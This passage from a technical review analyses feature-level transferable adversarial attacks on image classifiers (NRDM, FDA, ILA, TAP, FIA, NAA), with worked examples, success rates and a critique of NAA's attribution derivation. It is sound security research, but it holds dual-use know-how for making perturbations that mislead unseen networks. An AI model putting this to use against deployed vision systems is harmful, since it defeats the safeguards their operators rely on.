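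| Change to the pixels | New $r$ | New $u$ | Squared feature distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One up, one down | 2 | ±0.8 | 0.64 | 2 |
| Both down | 1.8 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| Both up | 2.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 2.2 |

Moving the pixels in opposite directions gives the largest distance possible within the limit, 16 times that of lowering both, but leaves the score unchanged. An attacker who maximises distance would therefore use the entire pixel limit to change the irrelevant feature. Following the gradient from small random noise leads to the same result unless the noise moves both pixels by nearly the same amount.

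The last two rows show a separate fault. Lowering both pixels reduces the correct class's score and raising both increases it, but the distance is the same because squaring removes the sign. In a real layer, positive features raise the correct class's score and negative features lower it, so an attacker should weaken the positive ones and strengthen the negative ones. An objective that rewards any movement away from the clean values may weaken both, and weakening a negative feature makes the correct answer harder to change.

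The scale of a neuron, such as the factor of 4 in $u$, is partly arbitrary. In networks whose only nonlinearity is setting negative sums to zero, multiplying a neuron's activation by 4 and dividing the weights applied to it by 4 leaves every output unchanged, but makes the neuron's contribution to the squared distance 16 times as large. If $u$ were $x_1 - x_2$, the distance would be 0.04 in all three rows.

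The example does not show how often these faults matter in practice. A real feature map has many thousands of neurons, and a change that maximises total distance is likely to move some of the relevant ones too. An untargeted attack also succeeds if any wrong class overtakes the correct one. Both points may explain why NRDM succeeds so often despite its objective.

### The Activation Attack: moving towards another image

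Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, gave the change a destination. Their Activation Attack starts with the image to be altered, $x$, and a photograph $x_t$ from the class that the attacker wants the victim to predict. It minimises

$$\left\| h(x_t) - h(x') \right\|_2$$

using the same sign steps and momentum as MI-FGSM. For each image, they picked a target class at random and then, from a small library of examples, the photograph whose activations were farthest from those of the image.

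The objective pushes the altered image's features toward the whole feature map of $x_t$, but it still weights every neuron equally, including those that respond to the background and do not affect the class.

They compared it with a targeted version of MI-FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.07$ on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 18 out of 255), with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim.

| Image collection | Attack | Any wrong class (%) | Target class (%) |
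|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Targeted MI-FGSM | 84.1 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Activation Attack | 91.5 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet | Targeted MI-FGSM | 47.8 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | Activation Attack | 80.6 | 2.6 |

On ImageNet, the attack caused errors on 80.6% of images but produced the intended class on only about 2.5%. Moving features a long way disrupted the victim network's decision without controlling which class it chose. The 2019 paper attributes this to the layout of classes in feature space, which seems to differ more between these less accurate networks. None of the ImageNet layers separated the classes well, so moving an image's features towards those of one photograph did not necessarily move them towards the rest of that photograph's class. The baseline used for comparison also targeted a particular class, and an untargeted baseline might have caused more errors.

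On CIFAR-10, adversarial images from the DenseNet-121 layers that transferred best were closer to the originals in pixel values than images from other layers, but farther away along the two directions in which clean images vary most. This is some evidence against the idea that middle-layer attacks transfer better because they make a larger total pixel change within the limit, although Inkawhich and colleagues describe the analysis as inconclusive.

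### FDA: splitting neurons at the mean

The feature disruptive attack, FDA, was the first of the five to treat some neurons as supporting the current prediction and others as opposing it. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, argued that an attacker should lower the activations that support the prediction and raise the rest. Finding out which is which is hard, so they used a shortcut. At each position of the feature map, they averaged the clean activations over all channels and treated a neuron as supporting the prediction if it was above that average. The attack then maximises

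$$\sum_{\ell} \left[ \log \left\| h_\ell(x')_{\text{below}} \right\|_2 - \log \left\| h_\ell(x')_{\text{above}} \right\|_2 \right]$$

where "below" and "above" refer to the clean values, and the sum runs over every layer that applies a nonlinear function.

Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that a high activation does not always support the prediction, and call the split a usable approximation. When the split is wrong, FDA helps the correct class by weakening strong features that count against it and strengthening weak features that support it. FDA also does not account for how much each neuron within a group affects the decision.

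In the two-pixel example, the average of $r = 2$ and $u = 0$ is 1, so FDA's objective favors lowering $r$ and increasing the size of $u$. The best perturbation under this objective moves the pixels in opposite directions, which gives $u$ a size of 0.8 and leaves the score at 2. The split correctly identifies $r$ as the relevant feature, but the attack uses its whole budget to change $u$.

The main experiments tested how thoroughly FDA disrupts the predictions of a network whose weights the attacker knows. On Inception-ResNet-v2 at $\epsilon = 4$, FDA fooled the network on 99.6% of images, compared with 94.2% for an iterative attack on the loss. Among the misled images, the originally predicted class fell to an average rank of 488 out of 1,000 with FDA and 314 with the loss-based attack.

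Ganeshan and colleagues also showed that an attack on the loss can change the prediction while leaving much of the feature map intact. They searched for an image that produced the same deep activations as an adversarial image. After an ordinary attack, the reconstruction still looked like one made from the clean photograph, but after FDA it did not. The prediction can therefore change without a large change in the features, as well as the reverse.

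Ganeshan and colleagues' evidence on transfer comes mainly from a photo-captioning system. Its developers had started from Inception-v3 and trained it further, and the attacks were computed on the original Inception-v3. A standard score for agreement with human captions fell from 103.2 to 4.9 with FDA and to 49.2 with MI-FGSM, while pure noise in place of a photograph scored 2.8. FDA's effect is large, but this is a much easier test than transfer to an independently trained classifier, because further-trained copies of one model keep very similar activations, as Gupta and colleagues found in language models.

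### ILA: going further along a first attack's direction

The intermediate level attack (ILA) takes its direction from an existing adversarial image instead of sorting neurons. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (2018), the first version of the work, is based on the hypothesis that the best layer to attack is the last one whose features other networks share.

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) developed the method in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*. They reasoned that an ordinary attack finds a direction that is imperfect but much better than random noise, and that pushing further in roughly that direction should help. A larger change in pixel space is more visible, but the change in an intermediate layer's activations can grow while the pixels stay within the same limit.

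Let $x'$ be the image from the first attack and $x''$ the image that ILA is looking for. Write $\Delta' = h(x') - h(x)$ and $\Delta'' = h(x'') - h(x)$. The main version of the attack maximises the dot product

$$\Delta'' \cdot \Delta' = \sum_j \Delta''_j \, \Delta'_j$$

over all neurons $j$. This rewards a large change, but only the part of it that points the same way as $\Delta'$. A second version has separate terms for size and direction:

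$$\alpha \, \frac{\|\Delta''\|_2}{\|\Delta'\|_2} + \frac{\Delta'' \cdot \Delta'}{\|\Delta''\|_2 \, \|\Delta'\|_2}$$

It transferred somewhat better when Huang and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for each network, but the dot product worked well without tuning.

They ran a first attack for ten steps, returned to the clean image and ran ILA for ten more, then compared the result with 20 steps of the first attack. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, ILA raised the error rate of another network, GoogLeNet, from 54.9% to 62.3% when the first attack was MI-FGSM. When the first attack was Carlini-Wagner, which transferred poorly by itself, the error rate rose from 9.4% to 42.7%.

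ILA can also improve adversarial images made with TAP. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate on ImageNet, applying ILA to TAP's images raised the error rate of Inception-v4 from 63.7% to 84.8% and that of Inception-ResNet-v2 from 59.3% to 79.9%. Huang and colleagues wrote their own version of TAP because no code was available, and its 63.7% error rate on Inception-v4 is well below the 77.9% that Zhou and colleagues reported. The two tests used different images, so the lower rate does not necessarily mean Huang and colleagues' version had a mistake, but it leaves the size of ILA's advantage uncertain.

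They also proposed a way to choose the layer without testing on any other network. For each candidate layer, the attacker runs ILA and records how much larger the resulting change is than the change from the first attack, at every layer of the surrogate. Some of these curves peak at the layer under attack, and the rule picks the deepest layer where this happens. With MI-FGSM as the first attack, it picked the best layer for three of the four surrogates. For the fourth, GoogLeNet, its choice gave error rates on other networks at most 1.3 percentage points below the best. The rule does not explain why the chosen layer works well.

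### A comparison with the surrogate held fixed

The inventors of these attacks used different surrogates, limits and victims, so their figures are not directly comparable. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, ran NRDM and FDA alongside MI-FGSM, which they call MIM, on 1,000 ImageNet images. All three used momentum, ten steps and $\epsilon = 16$. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the success rates were:

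| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-v2-152 | Inception-v3, ens3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 100.0 | 41.1 | 39.9 | 32.7 | 16.0 |
| NRDM | 90.9 | 61.3 | 53.9 | 50.8 | 9.8 |
| FDA | 81.3 | 42.9 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 8.9 |

NRDM transferred far better than MIM to the normally trained victims, so plain feature distance captures something that networks share. But NRDM failed on 9.1% of images against the surrogate itself, where MIM never failed. A lack of shared features cannot explain those failures, because the attacker had all of the surrogate's weights. The failures would be expected if NRDM used part of its perturbation budget on changes that did not affect the classification.

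On the ens3 network, both feature-level attacks did worse than MIM. Naseer and colleagues had found the same weakness in NRDM using a different surrogate. The two sets of results also agree on the Inception-v3 with ordinary adversarial training, which NRDM misled on 26.6% of images and MIM on 22.9%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the limits of NRDM and FDA to the two faults in the example: these attacks give all neurons equal importance, and they handle positive and negative features badly or not at all. Their figures fit this explanation but do not isolate the effect of these faults, because the attacks differ from MIM in their whole objective. Zhang and colleagues also made the comparison while introducing their own weighted attack.

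FDA's result probably depends on how Zhang and colleagues ran it. In their test, FDA misled Inception-v3 on only 81.3% of images. Ganeshan and colleagues report 99.8% when they attacked the network directly, with half as many steps and a quarter of the pixel limit that Zhang and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues describe FDA as an attack on one target layer, but the original combines every layer, including those near the output. If they attacked only one layer, the original FDA might have done better. NRDM may also have been at a disadvantage, since its inventors had advised against using Inception networks as surrogates.

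FDA's ranking changed with the surrogate. When Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-v2-152 as the surrogate, FDA misled Inception-v4 on 84.1% of images, compared with 70.9% for NRDM and 47.5% for MIM. It also did best on the ens3 network, with 27.9%, compared with 23.7% for NRDM and 24.2% for MIM. A crude split of the neurons can therefore work well with some surrogates, and FDA's weakness against ensemble adversarial training does not appear with every surrogate.

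The lead over MIM was also less consistent when all the attacks used DIM and a second technique for improving transfer. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, MIM then reached 70.0% on Inception-v4, ahead of NRDM at 66.7% and FDA at 50.4%. With ResNet-v2-152 as the surrogate, the same additions raised MIM's success on Inception-v3 from 54.1% to 81.8% but lowered NRDM's from 73.6% to 60.6%. Other methods thus seem able to achieve much of what unweighted distance achieves on normally trained victims.

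### How TAP and ILA use the decision

The criticism applies most fully to NRDM, because TAP also includes the classification loss, which depends on the decision. In the two-pixel example, suppose the attacker maximises the fall in the score plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance. Lowering both pixels gives $0.2 + 0.04\lambda$, and moving them in opposite directions gives $0.64\lambda$. The attacker therefore lowers both pixels, which is the useful change, as long as $\lambda$ is below one third. The classification loss prevents the fault only if the distance term is not weighted too heavily, and the distance term still does not depend on a feature's relevance or the sign of its change.

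Research on a related attack suggests that a classification loss increases disruption deep in the network. Inkawhich and colleagues (2020) found that a perturbation designed for an early layer disrupts that layer strongly but deeper layers less. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020) tracks such perturbations as they transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Without a classification loss, the disruption was high in the middle layers and dropped sharply in the last few. Adding cross-entropy raised it considerably in the final layers of both networks. These attacks aimed for a chosen class, so the result applies to TAP only by analogy.

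A comparison of TAP with NRDM supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, TAP misled the ens3 network on 58.1% of images and NRDM on 45.8%, although NRDM was much stronger on the normally trained Inception networks. TAP's advantage on ens3 could come from its classification loss or from its smoothing term, which helped against adversarially trained networks in the tests by Zhou and colleagues.

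ILA avoids the criticism in a different way. Its dot product multiplies each neuron's change by $\Delta'_j$, the change that the first attack made to the same neuron. These changes act as signed weights, and they carry some information about the decision if the first attack lowered the score. When a first attack lowers both pixels in the example, $\Delta'$ is $-0.2$ for $r$ and 0 for $u$, so ILA also lowers both pixels and gives $u$ no weight.

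But $\Delta'_j$ measures how far a neuron moved, not how much it affects the score. Suppose the first attack had lowered only the second pixel, by 0.1. The score would fall to 1.9, with $r$ changing by $-0.1$ and $u$ by $+0.4$. The irrelevant feature $u$ would then have four times the weight of the relevant feature $r$, so ILA would maximize the dot product by raising the first pixel and lowering the second. This would bring the score back up to 2, undoing the first attack's progress.

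How well ILA works thus depends on the direction it starts from. In an earlier version of their paper, Huang and colleagues define an ideal direction for each image as the permitted change that misleads the most networks in a large collection. They expect ILA to do better the more closely the first attack's change matches this direction at the chosen layer. Other researchers have since re-tested both TAP and ILA under shared settings. Neither method measures how a neuron affects the score. An attacker who wants to weight neurons by this effect has to compute the weights from the part of the surrogate above the layer.

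## The mathematics of weighting features by their effect on the decision

The layers above the attacked one turn the feature map into logits, so the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to the feature map gives the rate at which that logit changes with each neuron's activation. An attacker can use these rates to choose which neurons to change and in which direction. The methods differ in which images they use to compute the gradients and how they combine those gradients.

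### A weighted sum of activations

A soft mask gives each neuron $j$ in the chosen layer a weight $w_j$, which can be positive or negative. The attacker computes the weights once, before changing the image, and then minimises the weighted sum

$$L(x') = \sum_j w_j \, h_j(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

This lowers neurons with positive weights and raises neurons with negative ones. Changing a neuron with a weight of zero gains the attacker nothing.

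In the two-pixel example, where the score of the correct class was $r = x_1 + x_2$, using gradients as weights gives $r$ a weight of 1 and the irrelevant feature $u$ a weight of 0. $L$ then equals $r$, so the attacker lowers both pixels, which is the useful change that plain distance missed. The sign of the change also matters, because raising both pixels increases $L$, which the attacker is trying to lower.

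Gradient weights also remove the problem of arbitrary scale. Multiplying a neuron's activation by 4 and dividing its outgoing weights by 4 also divides its gradient by 4, so the product $w_j h_j$ stays the same.

Adding a constant to $L$ or multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change the attack. The constant does not affect the gradient. The multiplication changes only the gradient's size, and MI-FGSM, the momentum attack that minimises $L$ in the methods below, divides out that size at every step.

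### The gradient at the clean image

Write $F(x)$ for the logit of the correct class. The simplest mask is its gradient at the clean image,

$$w_j = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}(x),$$

and one backward pass from the logit to the chosen layer computes the weights for all neurons together.

With this mask, the attack's first step is the same as that of an attack on the logit itself. By the chain rule,

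$$\nabla_x L(x) = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} w = \nabla_x F(x).$$

The two attacks take the same first step and differ only from the second step on. An attack on the logit recomputes the gradient through the upper layers for each updated image, while the mask keeps the values computed on the clean image. Using the mask therefore amounts to replacing the upper layers with a linear approximation and computing only the lower layers exactly. This may reduce overfitting to the surrogate, but the upper layers still determine the attack's initial direction.

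Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, found this mask too noisy. When they plotted the gradients at a middle layer of VGG-16, they saw large values scattered over regions away from the object. They suspected that these values reflected peculiarities of the network.

### Averaging over masked copies

Their remedy was the aggregate gradient, which they used in the feature importance-aware attack, or FIA. They make $N$ copies of the image, black out a random selection of pixels in each, and add up the gradients:

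$$w = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_h F(x \odot M_n)$$

Here $M_n$ is an array the size of the image whose entries are 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies it with the image entry by entry. The constant $C$ scales the result to length 1, which does not affect the attack. Wang and colleagues used 30 masked copies, with $p = 0.3$ against normally trained victim models and $p = 0.1$ against adversarially trained ones, so an attacker needs some idea of how the victim was trained.

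Blacking out scattered pixels leaves an object's outline and broad texture in place, so Wang and colleagues expect the gradients for the object's own features to be similar on every copy. They expect the gradients for "noisy" features, which they take to be specific to one network, to vary between copies and largely cancel out.

Suppose the gradient on copy $n$ is $a + e_n$, where $a$ is the same for all copies and the $e_n$ are independent and average to zero. Averaging 30 copies then shrinks the typical size of the varying part by a factor of $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5, and leaves $a$ unchanged.

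This removes whatever depends on which pixels were blacked out, but not necessarily what is specific to the surrogate. A feature that the surrogate relies on in all 30 copies keeps its full weight even if no other network relies on it. The argument for FIA therefore also depends on the premise that the features peculiar to one network are the ones that masking disturbs.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

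A gradient at a single image can also miss features that matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input,

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. This is called saturation. Similarly, when an input contains ample evidence for a class, a small change in any one piece of that evidence may have very little effect on a classifier's output.

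Saturation also depends on which output the gradient comes from. A class's probability $p$ changes with its own logit at the rate $p(1-p)$, which is only 0.0099 when the network is 99% confident. Taking the gradient of the logit avoids this source of saturation, but not any in earlier layers.

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to explain predictions by giving each pixel a share of the output. They start from a baseline image $b$, usually black, and move in a straight line to the image $x$:

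$$x(s) = b + s(x - b), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

With a black baseline, these are copies of the photograph at every brightness from black to normal. The share for input $i$ is its total change multiplied by the average gradient along the line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x(s)) \, ds$$

In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the input changes by 2, so the input's share is 1, the whole output.

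The shares always add up to the change in the output. As $s$ increases, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d}{ds} F(x(s)) = \sum_i (x_i - b_i) \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x(s)),$$

and integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$F(x) - F(b) = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i.$$

This property is called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives meaning to the sign and size of each share. It also provides a way to check the calculation, because a program has to approximate the integral with a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the line usually brought the total within 5% of its exact value, and they advise using more points if the total is still too far off.

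They also argued that only path integrals satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements, and that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the first claim is false as stated. The original proof uses a cost-sharing theorem which assumes that greater demand never lowers the total cost, but a logit can fall when a pixel gets brighter. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding a requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, adds that every known proof fixes the kind of method and the path in advance.

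The choice of method is partly a matter of taste, even in simple cases. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$. An alternative that switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over both orders gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". One of the requirements is that inputs receive the same shares in any two networks that compute the same function. A surrogate and a victim compute different functions, so this requirement does not show that a mask built on one will transfer to the other.

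### Credit for a neuron

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden layers. The effect of a pixel on the logit passes through the neurons of any given layer, and the chain rule splits it among them:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j} \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Keeping only the term for neuron $j$, and adding up over pixels, gives the neuron attribution, which they call conductance:

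$$A_j = \sum_i (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}(x(s)) \, \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}(x(s)) \, ds$$

Summing $A_j$ over the layer restores the full gradient, so the attributions for any one layer also add up to $F(x) - F(b)$. A neuron's attribution is zero if the output never responds to it or if its activation does not change along the line.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the measure on 100 ImageNet photographs by switching off filters in GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, in order of attribution. The predicted class changed after an average of only 3.7 of the 5,484 filters were switched off, although for three images it took more than ten. So the attributions identify features that that network's decisions depend on, but removing a filter completely is a much larger intervention than slightly changing the pixels.

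### How NAA splits the integral

Zhang and colleagues, whose comparison of the unweighted attacks appeared above, used neuron attribution in their own attack, the neuron attribution-based attack (NAA). They first replace the integral with a sum over $n$ images $x_m = b + \frac{m}{n}(x - b)$. Swapping the order of the two sums then puts everything about the pixels in one factor:

$$A_j \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} p_m \, q_m$$

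$$p_m = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}(x_m), \qquad q_m = \sum_i (x_i - b_i) \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}(x_m)$$

The factor $p_m$ measures how strongly the later layers respond to the neuron at point $m$. The factor $q_m$ comes from the earlier layers and measures how fast the neuron's activation is changing there.

Next, Zhang and colleagues assume that the two sequences have zero covariance, which means that

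$$\sum_{m=1}^{n} (p_m - \bar p)(q_m - \bar q) = 0,$$

where bars denote averages over the $n$ points. Multiplying out the brackets turns this into

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} p_m \, q_m = \bar p \, \bar q,$$

so the average of the products becomes the product of the averages.

The last step simplifies $\bar q$. Adding up a neuron's rate of change along the whole line gives its total change, so $\bar q \approx h_j(x) - h_j(b)$. The result is the decomposed integral:

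$$A_j \approx \left( h_j(x) - h_j(b) \right) \times \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}(x_m)$$

In words, the attribution is roughly the change in activation multiplied by the average gradient along the path.

Apart from the error of using a finite sum, this approximation is off by exactly the covariance. Zhang and colleagues justify setting the covariance to zero by arguing that $p_m$ depends on the layers after the chosen one, $q_m$ depends on the layers before it, and these two parts of the network are independent. The two parts do have separate weights, but both factors vary along the same sequence of images, and the later layers receive the earlier layers' activations. If a neuron's activation grows quickly just as the output stops responding to it, $q_m$ is high where $p_m$ is low, and the covariance is negative.

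In a later attack, *DANAA*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023) kept the same step in the derivation but replaced the straight line with a path that follows the surrogate's gradient and adds random noise at each iteration. They state that the two sequences have zero covariance along this new path, but they report no test of this.

### The assumption in a worked example

Consider a network with one input $x$, one neuron and one output:

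$$h = 2\max(0, x - 1), \qquad F = \min(h, 1)$$

The baseline is $x = 0$ and the input is $x = 2$. As $x$ increases from 0 to 2, the neuron stays at 0 until $x = 1$ and then rises to 2. The output equals the neuron's value until both reach 1 at $x = 1.5$, and then stays at 1. The input affects the output only through this neuron, so by completeness the neuron's attribution must equal the entire change in the output, which is 1.

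The gradient of $F$ with respect to $h$ is 1 whenever $h$ is below 1, including the time the neuron spends at 0. That covers the first three quarters of the path. The average gradient is therefore 0.75, the activation changes by 2, and the decomposed integral gives

$$0.75 \times 2 = 1.5,$$

half as much again as the true value.

We divide the path into four equal steps, multiply the change in $h$ during each step by the gradient at the step's midpoint, and add the products.

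| Step in $x$ | Change in $h$ | Gradient at midpoint | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is exactly 1. This calculation and the decomposed integral use the same four gradients. The decomposed integral is wrong because it counts the first two gradients, when the neuron's activation was not changing, and because it multiplies by a change in activation, half of which had no effect on the output. More steps would not help, since the average gradient stays at 0.75.

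The approximation is exact if the neuron changes at a constant rate. Dhamdhere and colleagues discuss an example in which $h = 2x$, the output is $\min(h, 1)$, and the input runs from 0 to 1. (Their text prints "max", but only the minimum fits their numbers.) The average gradient is 0.5 and the activation changes by 2, so the decomposed integral correctly gives 1.

A soft mask depends on the neurons' relative attributions, which the error can distort because the covariance differs between neurons. Suppose the neuron in the example is $h_1$, a second neuron is $h_2 = x$, and the output is $\min(h_1, 1) + 0.6\,h_2$. The true attributions are 1 for $h_1$ and 1.2 for $h_2$. The decomposed integral gives 1.5 and 1.2, which reverses their order.

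The average gradient can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the output rises with $h_1$ at a rate of 1 until $h_1$ reaches 0.1, and then falls at a rate of 0.5. By the end of the path, the output has dropped by 0.85. The average gradient is still positive, at about 0.29, because the neuron is at zero for half the path, where the gradient is 1. An attacker using this average would lower the neuron, which would raise the output.

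These examples show that the error can be large, but not that it usually is. Many neurons in a real network switch on partway along the path, because any layer that sets negative sums to zero contains neurons that are inactive for a dark image and active for a normal one. Zhang and colleagues do not measure the covariance in the networks they attack.

### Whether speed required the assumption

Zhang and colleagues present the assumption as a way to save computation. The original formula contains the gradient of each neuron with respect to each pixel, and computing these separately takes one backward pass per neuron. They put the number of gradient computations at nearly a million per point on the path. For the ResNet-50 feature map with 200,704 neurons, 30 points would take about six million backward passes. The decomposed integral takes only 30 passes, because one backward pass from the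 logit gives $p_m$ for every neuron in the layer.

But the example with four steps also used one gradient per step, and it made no assumption about covariance. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, had published this method four years before NAA. They noticed that the troublesome sum over pixels is just the rate at which the neuron's activation changes along the path:

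$$\sum_i (x_i - b_i) \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}(x(s)) = \frac{d}{ds} h_j(x(s))$$

No backward pass is necessary to find it. The attacker runs the network on two neighbouring images and subtracts one activation from the other. The neuron attribution becomes

$$A_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j} \, \frac{d h_j}{ds} \, ds \approx \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}(x_m) \left( h_j(x_m) - h_j(x_{m-1}) \right).$$

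In the worked example, computing the gradients at the midpoints of the steps is better than computing them at the ends, because the third step ends at $h = 1$, where the output has a corner and no well-defined gradient. With many small steps, the difference disappears.

The network already computes the activations when it calculates the logit, so each step again requires computing about one gradient. Treating the sum over pixels as a rate of change saves computation, and this saving does not depend on zero covariance. Zhang and colleagues do not cite this result, but researchers in other areas have used it. For example, *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies it to a model that ranks search results.

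The assumption does provide something else that an attack needs, which is a fixed weight for each neuron. A neuron attribution describes the clean image, and recomputing it for each altered image would mean following a new path every time. The decomposed integral separates the activation, which the attacker can change, from the average gradient, which can stay fixed. One could get a fixed weight without the assumption by dividing the true attribution by the change in activation:

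$$w_j = \frac{A_j}{h_j(x) - h_j(b)}$$

This is also an average of the gradients along the path, but it counts each gradient in proportion to how much the neuron's activation was changing at that point. In the worked example it gives a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.75. It takes no more computation, but it becomes unstable for neurons whose activation is nearly the same at both ends of the path.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that assuming independence makes the attack transfer better. They imagine a victim that shares the surrogate's early layers and differs only in the later ones, and they say that an attack that accounts for how the two parts vary together would overfit to the surrogate. This is possible, but the average gradient comes entirely from the surrogate's later layers with or without the assumption, so dropping the covariance does not remove the dependence on those layers. Comparing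 the two weights in the same attack would test the argument directly.

It is also unclear how much precision matters. Shrikumar and colleagues tested their method on a small network for handwritten digits. They switched off the neurons that differed most from their values on a black image and compared the change in the score with the sum of the attributions. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 with the path integral and 255.3 with the plain gradient at the image multiplied by the change in activation. The path integral was no more accurate there, perhaps because such a small network saturates little. They caution against expecting the same result elsewhere.

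### FIA and NAA minimise the same sum

NAA allows the attacker to treat positive and negative attributions differently. Let $A_j(x')$ be the decomposed attribution with $h_j(x')$ in place of $h_j(x)$ and the average gradient held fixed. The attack minimises

$$\sum_{A_j \ge 0} f_p\left(A_j(x')\right) - \gamma \sum_{A_j < 0} f_n\left(-A_j(x')\right),$$

where $f_p$ and $f_n$ can emphasise large or small attributions, and $\gamma$ sets the importance of the negative ones. For their comparisons with other attacks, Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$ and made both functions linear. The two minus signs in the second sum then cancel, and the objective is simply the sum of all the attributions:

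$$\sum_j A_j(x') = \sum_j w_j \left( h_j(x') - h_j(b) \right) = \sum_j w_j \, h_j(x') - \sum_j w_j \, h_j(b)$$

Here $w_j$ is the average gradient. The last term does not depend on $x'$, so it has no effect on the attack. The rest is the weighted sum that FIA minimises. FIA scales its mask to length 1 and NAA divides by $n$, but MI-FGSM removes this difference in scale. Both attacks use 30 gradients and, on Inception-v3, the same layer. In this form, they differ only in the images on which they compute those gradients. NAA uses copies of the photograph darkened by varying amounts, while FIA uses copies with random pixels blacked out.

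Little of the theory behind neuron attribution therefore applies to the attack. The change in activation, one of the two factors in the decomposed integral, affects the attack only through the constant. Completeness holds for the true attributions but does not constrain the average gradient alone.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with the average gradient, which they call internal influence, and found the average gradient much worse at identifying important filters. Switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction on only 5 of 100 images. They also object that its sign can be wrong. If a neuron computes $h = -x$ and the output is $h$, moving $x$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1, but the internal influence is $+1$.

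For an attacker, however, $+1$ is the right weight. Lowering $h$ lowers the score, and a positive weight means that the attacker should lower $h$. With the conductance of $-1$ as the weight, the attacker would raise $h$ and help the correct class. An explanation describes what a neuron contributed to the score, while an attacker needs to know how the score would respond if the neuron changed. The poor result with switched-off filters is less relevant for the same reason. That test favours neurons with large activations, and the mask does not need to account for the size of the activations.

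Zhang and colleagues criticise FIA because the gradient at the original image suffers from saturation. This criticism applies fully to the plain gradient but only partly to FIA, which computes its gradients on masked copies of the image. With 30% of the pixels black, these copies average to the photograph at 70% of its brightness, so FIA goes part of the way from the photograph to the black image, while NAA covers the whole path.

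In the example with two neurons, suppose $x$ is now a sum over many pixels, so that blacking out 30% of them lowers it from 2 to about 1.4. The gradient for $h_2$ is always 0.6, but the weight of $h_1$ depends on the method.

| Mask | Value of $x$ at which the gradient is computed | Weight of $h_1$ | Weight of $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the clean image | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| FIA, 10% of pixels blacked out | about 1.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
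| FIA, 30% of pixels blacked out | about 1.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| NAA | evenly spread from 0 to 2 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| True attribution divided by change in activation | 0 to 2, counted by change in activation | 0.5 | 0.6 |

FIA gives $h_1$ no weight when 10% of the pixels are blacked out, but more weight than $h_2$ when 30% are. NAA avoids this jump by taking gradients across the whole range.

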